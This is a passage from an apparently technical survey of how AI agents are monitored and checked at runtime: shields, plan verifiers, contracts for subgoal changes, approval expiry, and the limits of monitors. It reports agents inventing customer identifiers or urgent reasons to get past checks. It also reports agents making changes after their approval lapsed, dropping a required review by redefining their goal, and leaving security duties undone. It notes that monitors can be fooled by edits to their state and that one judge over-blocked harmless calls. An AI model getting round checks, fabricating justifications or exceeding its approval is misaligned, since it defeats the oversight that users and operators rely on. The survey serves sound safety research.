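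The researchers also ran both systems on 97 benchmark tasks. Both passed a working plan in 42 cases and blocked the plan in 17. In 16 cases, only one of the systems let the agent complete the task. In the remaining 22, the plans passed both systems but did not do what the user had asked.

CaMeLoT can partly address this by deriving requirements from the user's request. A language model fills in fixed forms such as "b only after a", and ordinary code turns them into formulas. In 85 of the 97 tasks, the derived requirements named exactly the state-changing calls that a correct solution needs. These requirements can catch a plan that does nothing and therefore breaks no security rule.

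CaMeLoT and Soteria simplify plans differently. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions in the code and treats every branch as possible. For example, a plan might open a ticket if an alert is serious, and later close the ticket if the alert is serious. This plan closes every ticket it opens, but CaMeLoT would reject it because its analysis includes a path on which the alert is serious at the first check and not at the second. Soteria tracks the condition in Σ, so it could rule this path out. However, CaMeLoT can handle loops by assuming that they may repeat any number of times, while Soteria rejects them.

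### After a refusal

When a check blocks a step, the safest response may be to stop, as long as the agent has not left things half done. Suppose a travel-booking agent cancels a customer's old flight, and a check then blocks it from booking the new one. If the agent stops there, it has followed every rule but left the customer without a flight.

Most systems instead return an error and let the agent try again. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) measured how well this works with two fairly small open-weight models on simulated airline and retail conversations. The checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered in 21% of cases at best and almost never in complex retail tasks. Unsafe completions came mainly from agents making up a customer's identifier to get past the authentication step.

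Tests of Agent-C and tests by Hong and colleagues showed that checking need not cause this loss. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of Sah's result as very low because it rests on one study in a narrow domain.

They also suggest a mechanism that nobody has tested on these agents. Language models may seldom encounter refusals in training, so a refusal puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make mistakes, which can lead to further refusals. In imitation learning theory, when errors build on each other like this, an error rate of ε per step can produce errors that grow with T²ε over T steps, compared with Tε when they don't.

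In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that agents got stuck in this way. In one task, a traveler asked for business class on a short flight, which the company's manual allows only for an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without offering an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. Unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason when a business-class booking was rejected. In another task, a language-model judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, on the mistaken ground that the agent needed the user's confirmation.

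When MENTOR refuses a call, it also suggests one to make instead. It translates the manual into temporal rules and solves a game between agent and environment, much as a shield does. The solution shows which calls are unsafe in each situation and which bring the agent closer to meeting its open obligations. If the agent tries to book before making the distance check that the manual requires, MENTOR returns that check with the cities already filled in. If the agent asks for business class without a valid reason, MENTOR returns the same booking in economy.

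MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing while an obligation is open. To avoid an endless run, it stops blocking after a set number of calls, so the agent can still end a task without meeting the obligation.

The researchers counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. The table shows the results for two commercial models in four domains.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini: alone | GPT-5.4 mini: with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: alone | Claude Haiku 4.5: with MENTOR |
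|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

An agent must understand the advice to benefit from it, and Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, sometimes could not use it. For such models, MENTOR can also intervene while the model is writing a tool call, by ruling out forbidden tool names and making suitable ones more likely. This raised Llama 3.1's results from 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the domain.

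MENTOR lets the agent choose another permitted call, unlike a shield that overwrites the agent's action. But MENTOR's suggestion comes from the manual, and the traveler might prefer to cancel the trip or have an urgent reason that wasn't in the request. MENTOR is not designed for tasks in which the agent talks with people, so it offers no way to ask the traveler.

### Verified replacement plans

Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that responded to a violation by generating new plan steps that satisfy the rules. Agent-C could replace a single call, and the other systems blocked the action or aborted the run. CaMeLoT, MENTOR and Soteria appeared between September and November.

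| System | What the agent gets instead | When | What the system has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Another call | During the run | Some continuation can still satisfy the rules |
| MENTOR | A suggested call | During the run | The call is permitted and helps meet an open obligation |
| Soteria | The remaining branches of the plan | During the run | The whole plan, if verification succeeded |
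| Soteria and CaMeLoT | A repaired plan | Before the plan starts | The whole repaired plan |

The new systems only partly close the gap. Soteria can offer a verified alternative during a run only if the plan already contains one. If no branch fits, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning while the monitor blocks any violations. MENTOR's suggestions can lead an agent through a whole task, but the agent receives them one call at a time.

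Suppose the robot is halfway down corridor B when it comes to a wet floor that its plan doesn't mention. It needs a new route that starts from its current position and battery charge and accounts for the duties it has already performed. Soteria comes closest to providing this in conversations, where it writes and verifies a new plan after each message from the customer. It does not do this when a call is blocked in the middle of a plan.

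### Recovering when a rule is already broken

These systems assume that the run has obeyed the rules so far. Suppose instead that the ward manager withdraws the robot's clearance while it is in the operating area. The hospital now forbids it to stay there, and its sample box has also come open. Closing the box would leave the robot in a forbidden place, and driving out would leave the box open. A check that accepts an action only if no rule is broken afterwards would refuse both and keep the robot where it is.

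*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a language-model agent that controls a simulated power grid. At the start of each run, some lines are already overloaded, and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. Before each action, the system simulates the result on a copy of the grid and decides whether to accept the action. If the system rejects it, the agent can propose another, up to three proposals per step. The paper compared four tests for accepting an action, first in three scenarios and then in all 24.

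| An action passes if | Recovered, 3 scenarios | Recovered, 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload rises by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload gets noticeably worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The strict test had to fail, because the researchers had selected scenarios that no single action could solve. Every recovery in them requires intermediate steps that leave some line overloaded, and the strict test rejects any such step. Removing the test would not have helped, because in the smaller comparison the agent recovered in only one of 21 runs without any test.

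Testing the total overload allows progress but can accept actions that make one line much worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 passes because the total falls from 20 to 19.1, even though one line's overload nearly doubles. Accepting such a step also ends the search for a better one. Zhou and colleagues found that agents under this test could get stuck in partly repaired states. In one of the three scenarios, a separate control program fully repaired the grid from such a state.

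Checking only for newly overloaded lines worked almost as well as the full test in normal runs. But this check accepted 11 of 120 constructed attacks that shifted the load onto an already overloaded line, while the full test accepted none.

The method requires a simulator that correctly predicts the effect of each action, as the simulator in these experiments did. The full test also tolerates an increase of about 5% per step, because some controls can't be set exactly. Over eight steps, these increases could compound to about 48% on a single line.

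The full test would leave some robots stranded. If the hospital raises the minimum charge to 20% while the robot has 18% left and is one segment from the charger, driving there would reduce the charge to 14%. The test would reject the trip because it worsens the existing violation, and the robot would stay in the corridor until its battery ran out. A check can approve a recovery that temporarily worsens a violation only if it evaluates the whole route to the charger.

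## Authorizing changes to the agent's subgoals

Most of the checks so far take the agent's goal as given, but an agent that changes its plan often changes its subgoals too. Zhu and Wang study the resulting case, in which every tool call is permitted but the subgoals together no longer make up the task the principal approved.

### One action, two histories

The main example is an agent that investigates a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review of it, and route live traffic to whichever version is selected. Live traffic must never reach an unreviewed version.

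| Step | Approved course | Drifted course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the unreviewed version | Select the unreviewed version |
| 2 | Record a review | Route live traffic |
| 3 | Route live traffic | |

In the drifted course, the agent has replaced the completion condition with an easier one, "production responds", and dropped the review.

Both courses consist entirely of permitted actions. A check that uses only a fixed list of such actions receives the same input, "route live traffic", in both courses, so it has to give the same answer. Allowing the action lets the drifted course send live traffic to an unreviewed version, while blocking it prevents the agent from finishing the approved course. Zhu and Wang prove the general point with a policy that permits action a alone and action b alone, but not a followed by b.

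The proof covers only checks without memory. If the release system stores whether someone has reviewed the selected version, a rule for the routing step can check that record, just as the hospital's monitor could check for a clearance at the door. An automaton that tracks the review would also stop the drifted course at the routing step. Zhu and Wang's check rejects it earlier, when the agent proposes the new subgoal, and also covers changes that don't affect the order of actions.

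*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of permitted tools with policies that remember earlier calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The list has to include the payment tool, so it permits any amount to any account. Sapien's policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in them. The paper assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether each policy still left a way to carry out the attack. On 212 attacks built around Toolathlon's long tasks, the lists blocked 32.4% and Sapien blocked 64.6%. The gap isn't due to memory alone, because the lists also had no conditions on a tool's inputs. The attacks were also designed to target tools that the task itself needs, which makes them hard for a list to block.

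### The contract

Zhu and Wang start from a *task contract* that the principal has approved. For the release example, a small contract could look like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted traces | Select, record a review, route, in this order, or any beginning of this sequence |
| Forbidden states | Live traffic goes to an unreviewed version |
| Resources | The servers of this one program |
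| Obligations | Record a review |
| Closing condition | A reviewed version receives live traffic |

The agent's subgoals form a graph below this contract, and each subgoal has its own permitted continuations, resources, obligations and closing condition. The agent can propose to create, replace, delegate or combine subgoals. Each proposal must include evidence in a fixed format that a separate checker can test. A plain-language explanation from the agent doesn't count as evidence.

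Somebody has to write the contract, and writing it automatically is error-prone. An earlier system, described in Zhu and Wang's *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), derived limits of this kind from the user's request. No unsafe action was completed in their full test runs, but the system accepted unsafe authority at a rate of 9% to 27%, depending on the model, all in drafts that never ran. They concluded that the main remaining problem was the precision of the derived limits.

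### No broader than before

The central test compares what the agent could do after the change with what it was still allowed to do before:

K_Δ ⊆ K_p ∩ t⁻¹L_C

- Δ is the proposed change.
- K_Δ is the set of all action sequences that could follow if the change took effect, including the work that remains from the old plan.
- K_p is the set of sequences that the parent goal, the goal directly above the changed one, still permits.
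- t is the trace of protected actions so far.
- L_C is the set of traces that the contract C permits.
- t⁻¹L_C is the set of sequences that may still follow t under the contract.
- The sign ∩ keeps only sequences that are in both sets, and ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

Suppose the agent has just selected the unreviewed version. The contract now permits it to do nothing more, record a review, or record a review and then route traffic. If the parent goal permits the same three continuations, the checker accepts the approved course. The drifted proposal includes routing traffic without a review, which is not one of the three, so the checker rejects it before any traffic moves.

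The parent's set K_p matters when the agent has already narrowed a subgoal. For example, if the agent has delegated only the review to a helper, the helper can't add a subgoal that routes traffic, even though the contract allows routing traffic for the task as a whole.

Since each change can only keep or narrow what the agent may do, the original contract must permit every alternative the agent might need. The hospital robot could switch to corridor B only if its contract already permitted that route. Otherwise, the hospital would have to approve a new contract, which starts a new execution. Tiffany and colleagues report the same weakness in their policies. A task can fail when a tool breaks and the agent needs a workaround the policy's author didn't foresee.

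One partial remedy is to leave gaps in the contract and specify how the agent may fill them. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a project's owner and send that person a report. The contract authorizes one message and lets a search of the workspace supply the recipient, but the search result can't authorize a second message or a different file. In 1,349 attack cases from two benchmarks, no attack succeeded, and the agent still completed 77% of the users' tasks on one benchmark and 83% on the other. The method assumes that the field naming the owner is genuine, so an attacker who can edit that field could still redirect the report.

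### Resources, obligations and closing conditions

A change can pass the inclusion test and still alter the task, so Zhu and Wang add further tests. No continuation may reach a forbidden state, and the new subgoals together may not use resources beyond those of the parent goal and the contract. An obligation stays open until the agent supplies evidence of a kind the contract accepts. The agent can't avoid a required review by leaving it out of the new subgoal or by stating that it has taken place.

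The new subgoal's closing condition, together with the remaining work, must also guarantee the parent's closing condition. This rules out "production responds" as a closing condition, because an unreviewed version can respond too. It would also prevent the hospital robot from replacing "hand over the sample in the laboratory" with "leave the box outside the laboratory door".

*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a simpler test for delegated work. It compares the helper's permissions with the delegating agent's one set at a time, covering the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations and the destinations. The helper can't have any permission the delegating agent lacks, and it must be allowed fewer further delegations. For example, an agent that may send a summary of a confidential contract only to the user and internal recipients can't give a helper permission to send it to an outside address. Comparing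 sets is quick, but sets don't record the order of operations, so a helper with permission to select, review and route could skip the review.

### The four verdicts

The checker first examines whether the proposal is well formed and belongs to the approved task, and returns "deny" if not. If the evidence is out of date, it returns "reauthorize". Otherwise, it searches the possible continuations for violations. It returns "deny" if it finds one that could really occur, and "indeterminate" if it lacks a trusted observation or reaches its size limit.

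If the checker returns "deny" or "indeterminate", the agent can propose a different change. Zhu and Wang prove that if the domain is finite and the checker searches all of it, the checker allows exactly the changes that satisfy every test. A harmless change would still fail if it fell outside the contract.

### Approvals that expire

An approved change can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Zhu and Wang therefore tag the evidence with version numbers for the rules, the relevant facts and the subgoal graph. When a rule or relevant fact changes from outside, its version number increases, the evidence that depends on it expires, and all execution stops until the checker reapproves the current path. This happens even if the new rule is more lenient, because the checker tests whether the evidence is current and doesn't compare the old rule with the new one. The contract must declare which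 facts are relevant, and a change in a fact it omits doesn't invalidate evidence or stop execution.

Before each protected action, the agent must also reserve that exact action. Each reservation can be used only once. In one indivisible step, the system compares the version numbers again, executes the action, and updates the trace and the remaining permissions, so the rules cannot change between the check and the action.

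*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows why this step has to be indivisible. One session reads a file and queues a change for approval. A second session then writes a newer version. If the system releases the first change, whose approval nobody has withdrawn, it overwrites the newer version. Checking the file's version before writing helps, but another write can still arrive between the check and the change.

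Failures of this kind occur in products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change. In one OpenClaw case, the user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the old approval still worked.

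The conditions must also hold for the same approval, so testing each one separately isn't enough. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 applies to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody grants approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A check for an active approval passes because approval 3 is still active, and a check for evidence about version 8 passes because of the evidence behind approval 4, although no active approval covers version 8.

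Language models are not a reliable substitute for this recheck. Santos-Grueiro had five models do service tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows how many of 36 runs per setting ended with an unauthorized change. Claude Fable 5's provider refused some requests, so its figures cover only the answered runs.

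| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The column without a signal overstates the models' carelessness, because they could not have discovered 22 of the 36 changes. But even among the 14 changes that their ordinary tools could reveal, the four models with complete data made between 8 and 13 unauthorized changes. A notice worked well for the stronger models, but it can't help if the approval disappears after the model's last turn and before the system executes the action.

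Stopping the whole execution after every relevant change is safe but can be wasteful. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to record which permissions depend on which instructions and facts, so that only the affected permissions expire. Suppose an agent is booking flights for two passengers, and the user changes passenger B's travel date. The permission for B's old flight expires, while the approvals for passenger A stay valid. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user's limit was $100, the agent asks only about B's limit. The user doesn't have to approve the same things again, but this works only if the graph contains every dependency. If the two passengers have to travel together and the graph doesn't record this, A's approval will stay valid when it should have expired.

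### What the theorems guarantee

Zhu and Wang prove two main theorems, one of which, the safety theorem, states that the agent's protected actions always stay within the traces the contract permits and never lead to a forbidden state. It holds provided, among other things, that every protected action passes through the check and the model of the actions' effects is accurate.

The proof follows the execution step by step. At the start, every permitted continuation is safe. An accepted change never adds to the set of permitted continuations. A protected action moves the agent one step along a continuation already in the set, so whatever remains is also safe. If a rule or fact changes from outside, the agent can't carry out any protected action until the checker has approved the path again.

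Under the other theorem, the contract's closing condition holds if all obligations have been met and the checker accepts the task as closed. The proof works upward from the lowest subgoals, since each accepted refinement guarantees the condition of the goal above it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will get that far, and both theorems still hold if the checker keeps rejecting the agent's proposals and it never finishes anything.

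### Forty-eight matched pairs

To test the mechanism, Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same contract, starting point and tools, but in one the subgoals change in an acceptable way and in the other they drift from the task. Zhu and Wang ran all 96 cases with their mechanism and with five simpler checks. All six completed every acceptable case, so the table shows only the 48 cases with drift.

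| Check | Stopped in time | Detected afterwards | Let through | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Final state only | 4 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Whole trace and planned continuation | 37 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Full mechanism | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

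Checking the whole trace gives the largest improvement. The trace check had access to the permitted sequences, the forbidden states, and all of the agent's past and planned actions, and it prevented all 33 forbidden states. The 11 cases it let through broke the contract in other ways. In five, the agent extended its resources, in five it used expired evidence, and in one it combined subgoals without the required evidence.

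The full mechanism stopped these 11 cases because it received information about resources, versions and combinations that the trace check did not, though a designer could also add this information to a trace check. Of the 48 drifted cases, the mechanism denied 43 and required reauthorization in five. In 38 cases, it rejected the new subgoal before the agent had carried out any protected action.

Zhu and Wang constructed all the cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the mechanism would perform in practice. The 48 pairs contain only 25 distinct structures. Half take the outline of their task from public benchmarks, but the researchers wrote the subgoal changes, and no language model had to propose a subgoal or supply evidence for it. Zhu and Wang also ran 16 of the cases through the tool-running code of each of two benchmarks. The verdicts matched, but this code only replayed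 prepared steps. The study therefore can't show how often real agents drift in these ways, whether they can produce the required evidence, or how they would respond to a denial.

### Subgoals that run in parallel

Two subgoals can each be harmless and still cause a violation together. Suppose one helper selects the unreviewed version and records a review, while another routes live traffic. Their three actions can happen in three orders:

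1. Select, review, route.
2. Select, route, review.
3. Route, select, review.

Only the first order is safe, because in the other two, live traffic reaches the selected version before its review. The checker therefore has to examine every order, or *interleaving*, that the proposal permits. It would reject this combination unless the agent added a condition that routing come after the review.

For subgoals with ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₘ actions and no conditions on their relative order, the number of interleavings is at most

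(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! · ℓ₂! · … · ℓₘ!)

The number of possible interleavings grows quickly. Two subgoals with five actions each have 252, two with six have 924, and three with four have 34,650. Zhu and Wang's program stores at most 256 continuations per goal and stops searching after 4,096 combined sequences. If all the actions differ, it could accept the pair with five actions each but would return "indeterminate" for the pair with six.

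Within these limits, approving a change was fast, taking a median of 0.17 milliseconds with four continuations and 24 milliseconds with 256. But an agent that delegates ordinary work to several helpers could easily exceed the limits, and then even a harmless combination wouldn't be approved. The agent can avoid this by setting more of the order in advance, but then some helpers have to wait for others.

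Zhu and Wang suggest methods that treat equivalent orders as one. Tiffany and colleagues avoid listing the orders by recording how far each subtask has progressed. Two subtasks of six actions each can be interleaved in 924 orders, but each subtask has only seven possible stages, counting the start, so there are just 49 combinations to track. Their system uses these combinations to check whether the next call fits the policy. It doesn't prove in advance that every order is safe, so the agent may still take a harmful order if the policy lets the two subtasks interleave freely.

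## What a passed check certifies

The checks described so far work in different ways, but their guarantees all have the same form:

(all assumptions hold) → (no execution breaks a written rule)

A shield mainly assumes that the surroundings behave as the environment model allows, while a plan verifier such as Soteria mainly assumes that every tool does what its contract states. The guarantee is that the robot will follow the rules if all the assumptions hold, so it remains true even if an assumption fails and the robot then breaks a rule. If the robot's log shows a broken rule, the hospital can conclude that at least one assumption was false.

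What a pass is worth depends on which rules a check can guarantee and on how likely the assumptions are to hold.

### The safety part and the liveness part of a rule

Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed that every rule that judges each trace by itself combines one safety property with one liveness property, according to *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005). An example is "keep the box shut until you reach the laboratory", with "until" as defined in temporal logic. A robot breaks the safety part if it opens the box on the way, and the liveness part if it never arrives.

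Every rule that accepts or rejects traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be the set of traces the rule accepts, and let S be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has a continuation in P. S is a safety property because any trace outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so every trace with that beginning is also outside S. Let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside S. Every trace in P is in both S and L, and any trace in both must be in P, so P is exactly their intersection. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, all of them are outside S and therefore in L.

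### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch an execution and halt it enforces nothing but safety properties. The argument has three steps.

1. The monitor sees only the present execution, so it can't enforce a rule that compares executions. For example, whether the robot's route reveals whose blood it is carrying depends on the routes it would have taken for other patients.
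2. The monitor doesn't know the future. If the trace so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to halt the run even if a later action would have put things right, because the run might end before that action.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad trace after finitely many steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The rule that the log must be signed after a handover doesn't meet the second. The log is unsigned right after the handover, so without a guarantee that the signature will follow, a monitor would have to forbid the handover.

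Schneider gives an example from online trade. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except delivery. But the seller may still do nothing, and halting the seller doesn't get the customer the goods.

Halting monitors are easy to combine. Several running side by side enforce all of their rules, and they never conflict as two shields can, because a halting monitor can always end the run. This only helps if ending the run is safe.

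### Events that a monitor can't prevent

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Deliver the sample by 10:00" is a safety property because a missed deadline can't be undone. But a monitor can't prevent time from passing, and halting the robot guarantees that the delivery will be late.

Schneider noticed this problem, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built a theory around it. They separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and compare two rules:

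- After a failure, nobody may log in for three minutes.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes.

A monitor can enforce the login rule by blocking logins until enough time has passed, but it can't enforce the delivery rule. If a request is still unmet after three minutes, the rule hasn't been broken yet, so the monitor has to let the run continue. The next clock tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't block a tick. It could refuse every request, but that would also block requests the system would have met on time, and Basin and colleagues require a monitor to leave acceptable executions alone.

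They therefore define a stricter kind of safety property. Every violation must become final at an action that the monitor can block.

"Never let the battery fall below 10%" is a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the robot can't enforce it, because a halted robot still uses power. A shield can enforce it if its environment model is right.

| Rule for the robot | Safety property? | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
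|---|---|---|
| Never enter the operating area without clearance | Yes | Yes, by blocking entry |
| Never let the battery fall below 10% | Yes | No, the battery drains anyway |
| Deliver the sample by 10:00 | Yes | No, the clock keeps running |
| Sign the log at some point after each handover | No | No |

### Withholding actions until a duty is done

A monitor with more power over the agent can enforce some liveness properties too. Ligatti and colleagues study monitors that can suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can hold the agent's actions until the whole sequence satisfies the rule, then release them together, similar to how databases handle transactions.

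One example is the rule that if a program does anything, it must eventually perform an audit. A monitor can enforce this liveness property without making the audit happen. It withholds all of the program's actions until the program performs the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions takes effect, and the empty trace satisfies the rule.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. Under such a rule, an endless trace is acceptable if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. At any moment, the monitor has released the longest acceptable beginning so far. If the trace is acceptable, another acceptable beginning always follows, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If it isn't, the monitor releases nothing after the last acceptable beginning.

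This class contains every safety property but only some liveness properties. It excludes the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens, if there is more than one file. A program that always opens the next file before closing the previous one obeys this rule, but it always has a file open, so the monitor would withhold its actions forever. The same can happen to an agent with overlapping duties.

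Withholding an action also isn't always possible. A software agent can delay a refund until the log entry exists, but the robot can't hand over a sample provisionally. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. The monitor may also be unable to insert the missing action, for instance because it lacks the necessary secret key.

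For tasks that end, it is simpler to forbid the agent from finishing while a duty is open, as MENTOR does. A monitor can block the agent from declaring the task finished, so this ban is an enforceable safety property. However, if the agent crashes or runs out of time before declaring the task finished, its open duties stay undone.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

All of these methods require duties to be written down. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents neglect unlisted duties that follow from the task. It uses SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure.

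In one task, an agent had to add a "Remember me" option to a backup program's login. It changed the login code, the tests of the new function passed, and it stopped. But it hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so a session cookie still worked after it should have expired.

| Share of runs | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the security tests | 80.77% | 75.82% |
| Contained a forbidden action | 30.00% | 33.52% |
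| Left a safety duty undone | 56.92% | 45.60% |

Some runs had both faults, so we subtract the runs with a forbidden action from all insecure runs. That leaves about 51% of GLM-5.3's runs, which were insecure only because something was missing. A guard that caught every forbidden action would still have passed all of them.

These shares need some caution. They cover only runs whose code worked, because the benchmark can't test the security of the rest. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, though GLM-5.3's percentages would fit 130 runs. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided which fault each insecure run had. The two faults are also hard to tell apart in programming. One reviewer might call the missing expiry check an undone duty, while another might call it the forbidden action of writing insecure login code.

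Feng and colleagues collected 240 real runs by coding agents to test whether models can spot undone duties. Half the runs ended with at least one open duty (2.83 on average), and half ended with none. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the runs, and two software engineers corrected the labels. The table shows how many open duties each model found, and for how many of the 120 runs with open duties it gave a complete list with no mistakes.

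| Model | Duties found | Fully correct lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% |
| Best existing guard model | 5.60% | 0.83% |
| ObligationGuard, 8 billion parameters | 57.52% | 21.67% |
| The same training, 14 billion parameters | 62.54% | 25.83% |

The first two rows show the best results among the 14 existing models. Feng and colleagues trained ObligationGuard on 40,000 artificial runs, and even its larger version missed more than a third of the duties. Five of the existing models found an average of 43% of the duties when the earliest duty arose within the last four actions of the run, but 25% when more than 16 actions followed it.

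Even incomplete lists of duties helped in another test, where an agent worked on 186 SusVibes tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, ObligationGuard gave it a list of open duties, and it could then continue. Without guidance, 6.5% of the tasks ended with code that was both working and secure. A plain reminder to recheck for security problems raised this to 8.1%, and ObligationGuard raised it to 15.1%. The share of working code hardly changed. Despite the improvement, ObligationGuard gives no guarantee in the sense of the theorems, because a model infers which duties exist and can miss some.

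### The assumptions behind a guarantee

Even for a rule that a monitor can enforce, the guarantee depends on several assumptions, and a single failure is enough to void it.

| Assumption | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every action passes through the check. | The check covers the agent's "delete file" tool, but the agent can also delete files with a typed command. |
| The agent executes the action that passed. | Somebody rewrites a script after the check has approved it. |
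| The environment model covers what can happen. | On a freshly waxed floor, each corridor segment uses 5% of the charge instead of 4%. |
| Observations are true and current. | The door system still shows a clearance that the ward manager withdrew a minute ago. |
| The checker works correctly. | The agent can write to the file that stores the monitor's state, and changes "no clearance" to "clearance". |
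| The rules say what their authors meant. | A refund rule accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card", including one for a card that doesn't exist. |

Schneider discusses the first assumption using the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A system may offer many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and the rule holds only if its author has found them all. Language-model agents make this harder because many can write and run their own programs.

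Schneider also requires that the monitored program be unable to interfere with the monitor. Engineers can largely ensure this in advance by running the monitor on a separate system and keeping it small enough to examine thoroughly. They can't secure the environment model or the observations in advance, because the building may change after they finish.

### Why plan changes strain the environment model

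An agent often changes its plan because the world differs from what it expected. The check that approves the new plan then relies on its environment model when that model is more likely than usual to be wrong.

This effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot makes 1,000 trips and its map is wrong on 50 of them. On 30 of those 50, the robot runs into the error and replans. On the 950 trips where the map is right, the robot still replans on 38, for instance because a nurse changes the request. The map is wrong on 5% of all trips, but on 44% of the trips with a plan change (30 of 68). A hospital that judged the map by its average performance would trust it far too much when the robot proposes a detour.

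If the environment model lists "corridor A is blocked" as a possible observation, the shield's calculation already accounts for the beds, and its guarantee still holds even though the robot's plan didn't allow for them. The guarantee may fail if the beds are there for a reason that the model leaves out. If the hospital is moving a whole ward, for example, corridor B may be full of equipment too.

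The standard shield construction guarantees nothing once something happens that the model excludes. In the battery example, the robot was at a junction with 22% charge, and the shield allowed it to take the branch that ended two segments from the charger. If the model excludes waxed floors, that approval guarantees nothing about the same trip on one.

| | Charge in the model | Charge on the waxed floor |
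|---|---|---|
| After the step | 18% | 17% |
| One segment back | 14% | 12% |
| At the charger | 10% | 7%, rule broken |

The shield worked correctly, because the step was safe according to its model. After the step, the robot has 17% charge, but the model requires at least 18% at this distance. The robot is now outside the winning region, and the proof that a safe action always exists applies only inside it. A designer can program an emergency response for this case, such as driving to the charger by the shortest route, but the proof doesn't cover that response either.

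The difference between 18% and 17% is visible immediately, so a separate monitor could detect it by comparing the model's predictions with the measurements, but in this example the alarm would come too late. The shield would have blocked the step if it had kept a reserve of 5 percentage points.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple formula for the effect of model errors. Suppose somebody has proved that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

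(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error probability ε of 0.1% per step, the formula gives a 99% probability of no violation over 10 steps, 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000 steps. The true probability may be higher, because not every model error leads to a violation. But a value of ε measured on ordinary trips is too low for a trip on which the robot has just had to replan. If ε is 1% on that trip, the probability for 100 steps falls from 90% to 37%.

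### A test environment with an open connection

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a serious case in which an assumption about an agent's surroundings was false. No shield failed, but the case shows that such an assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing.

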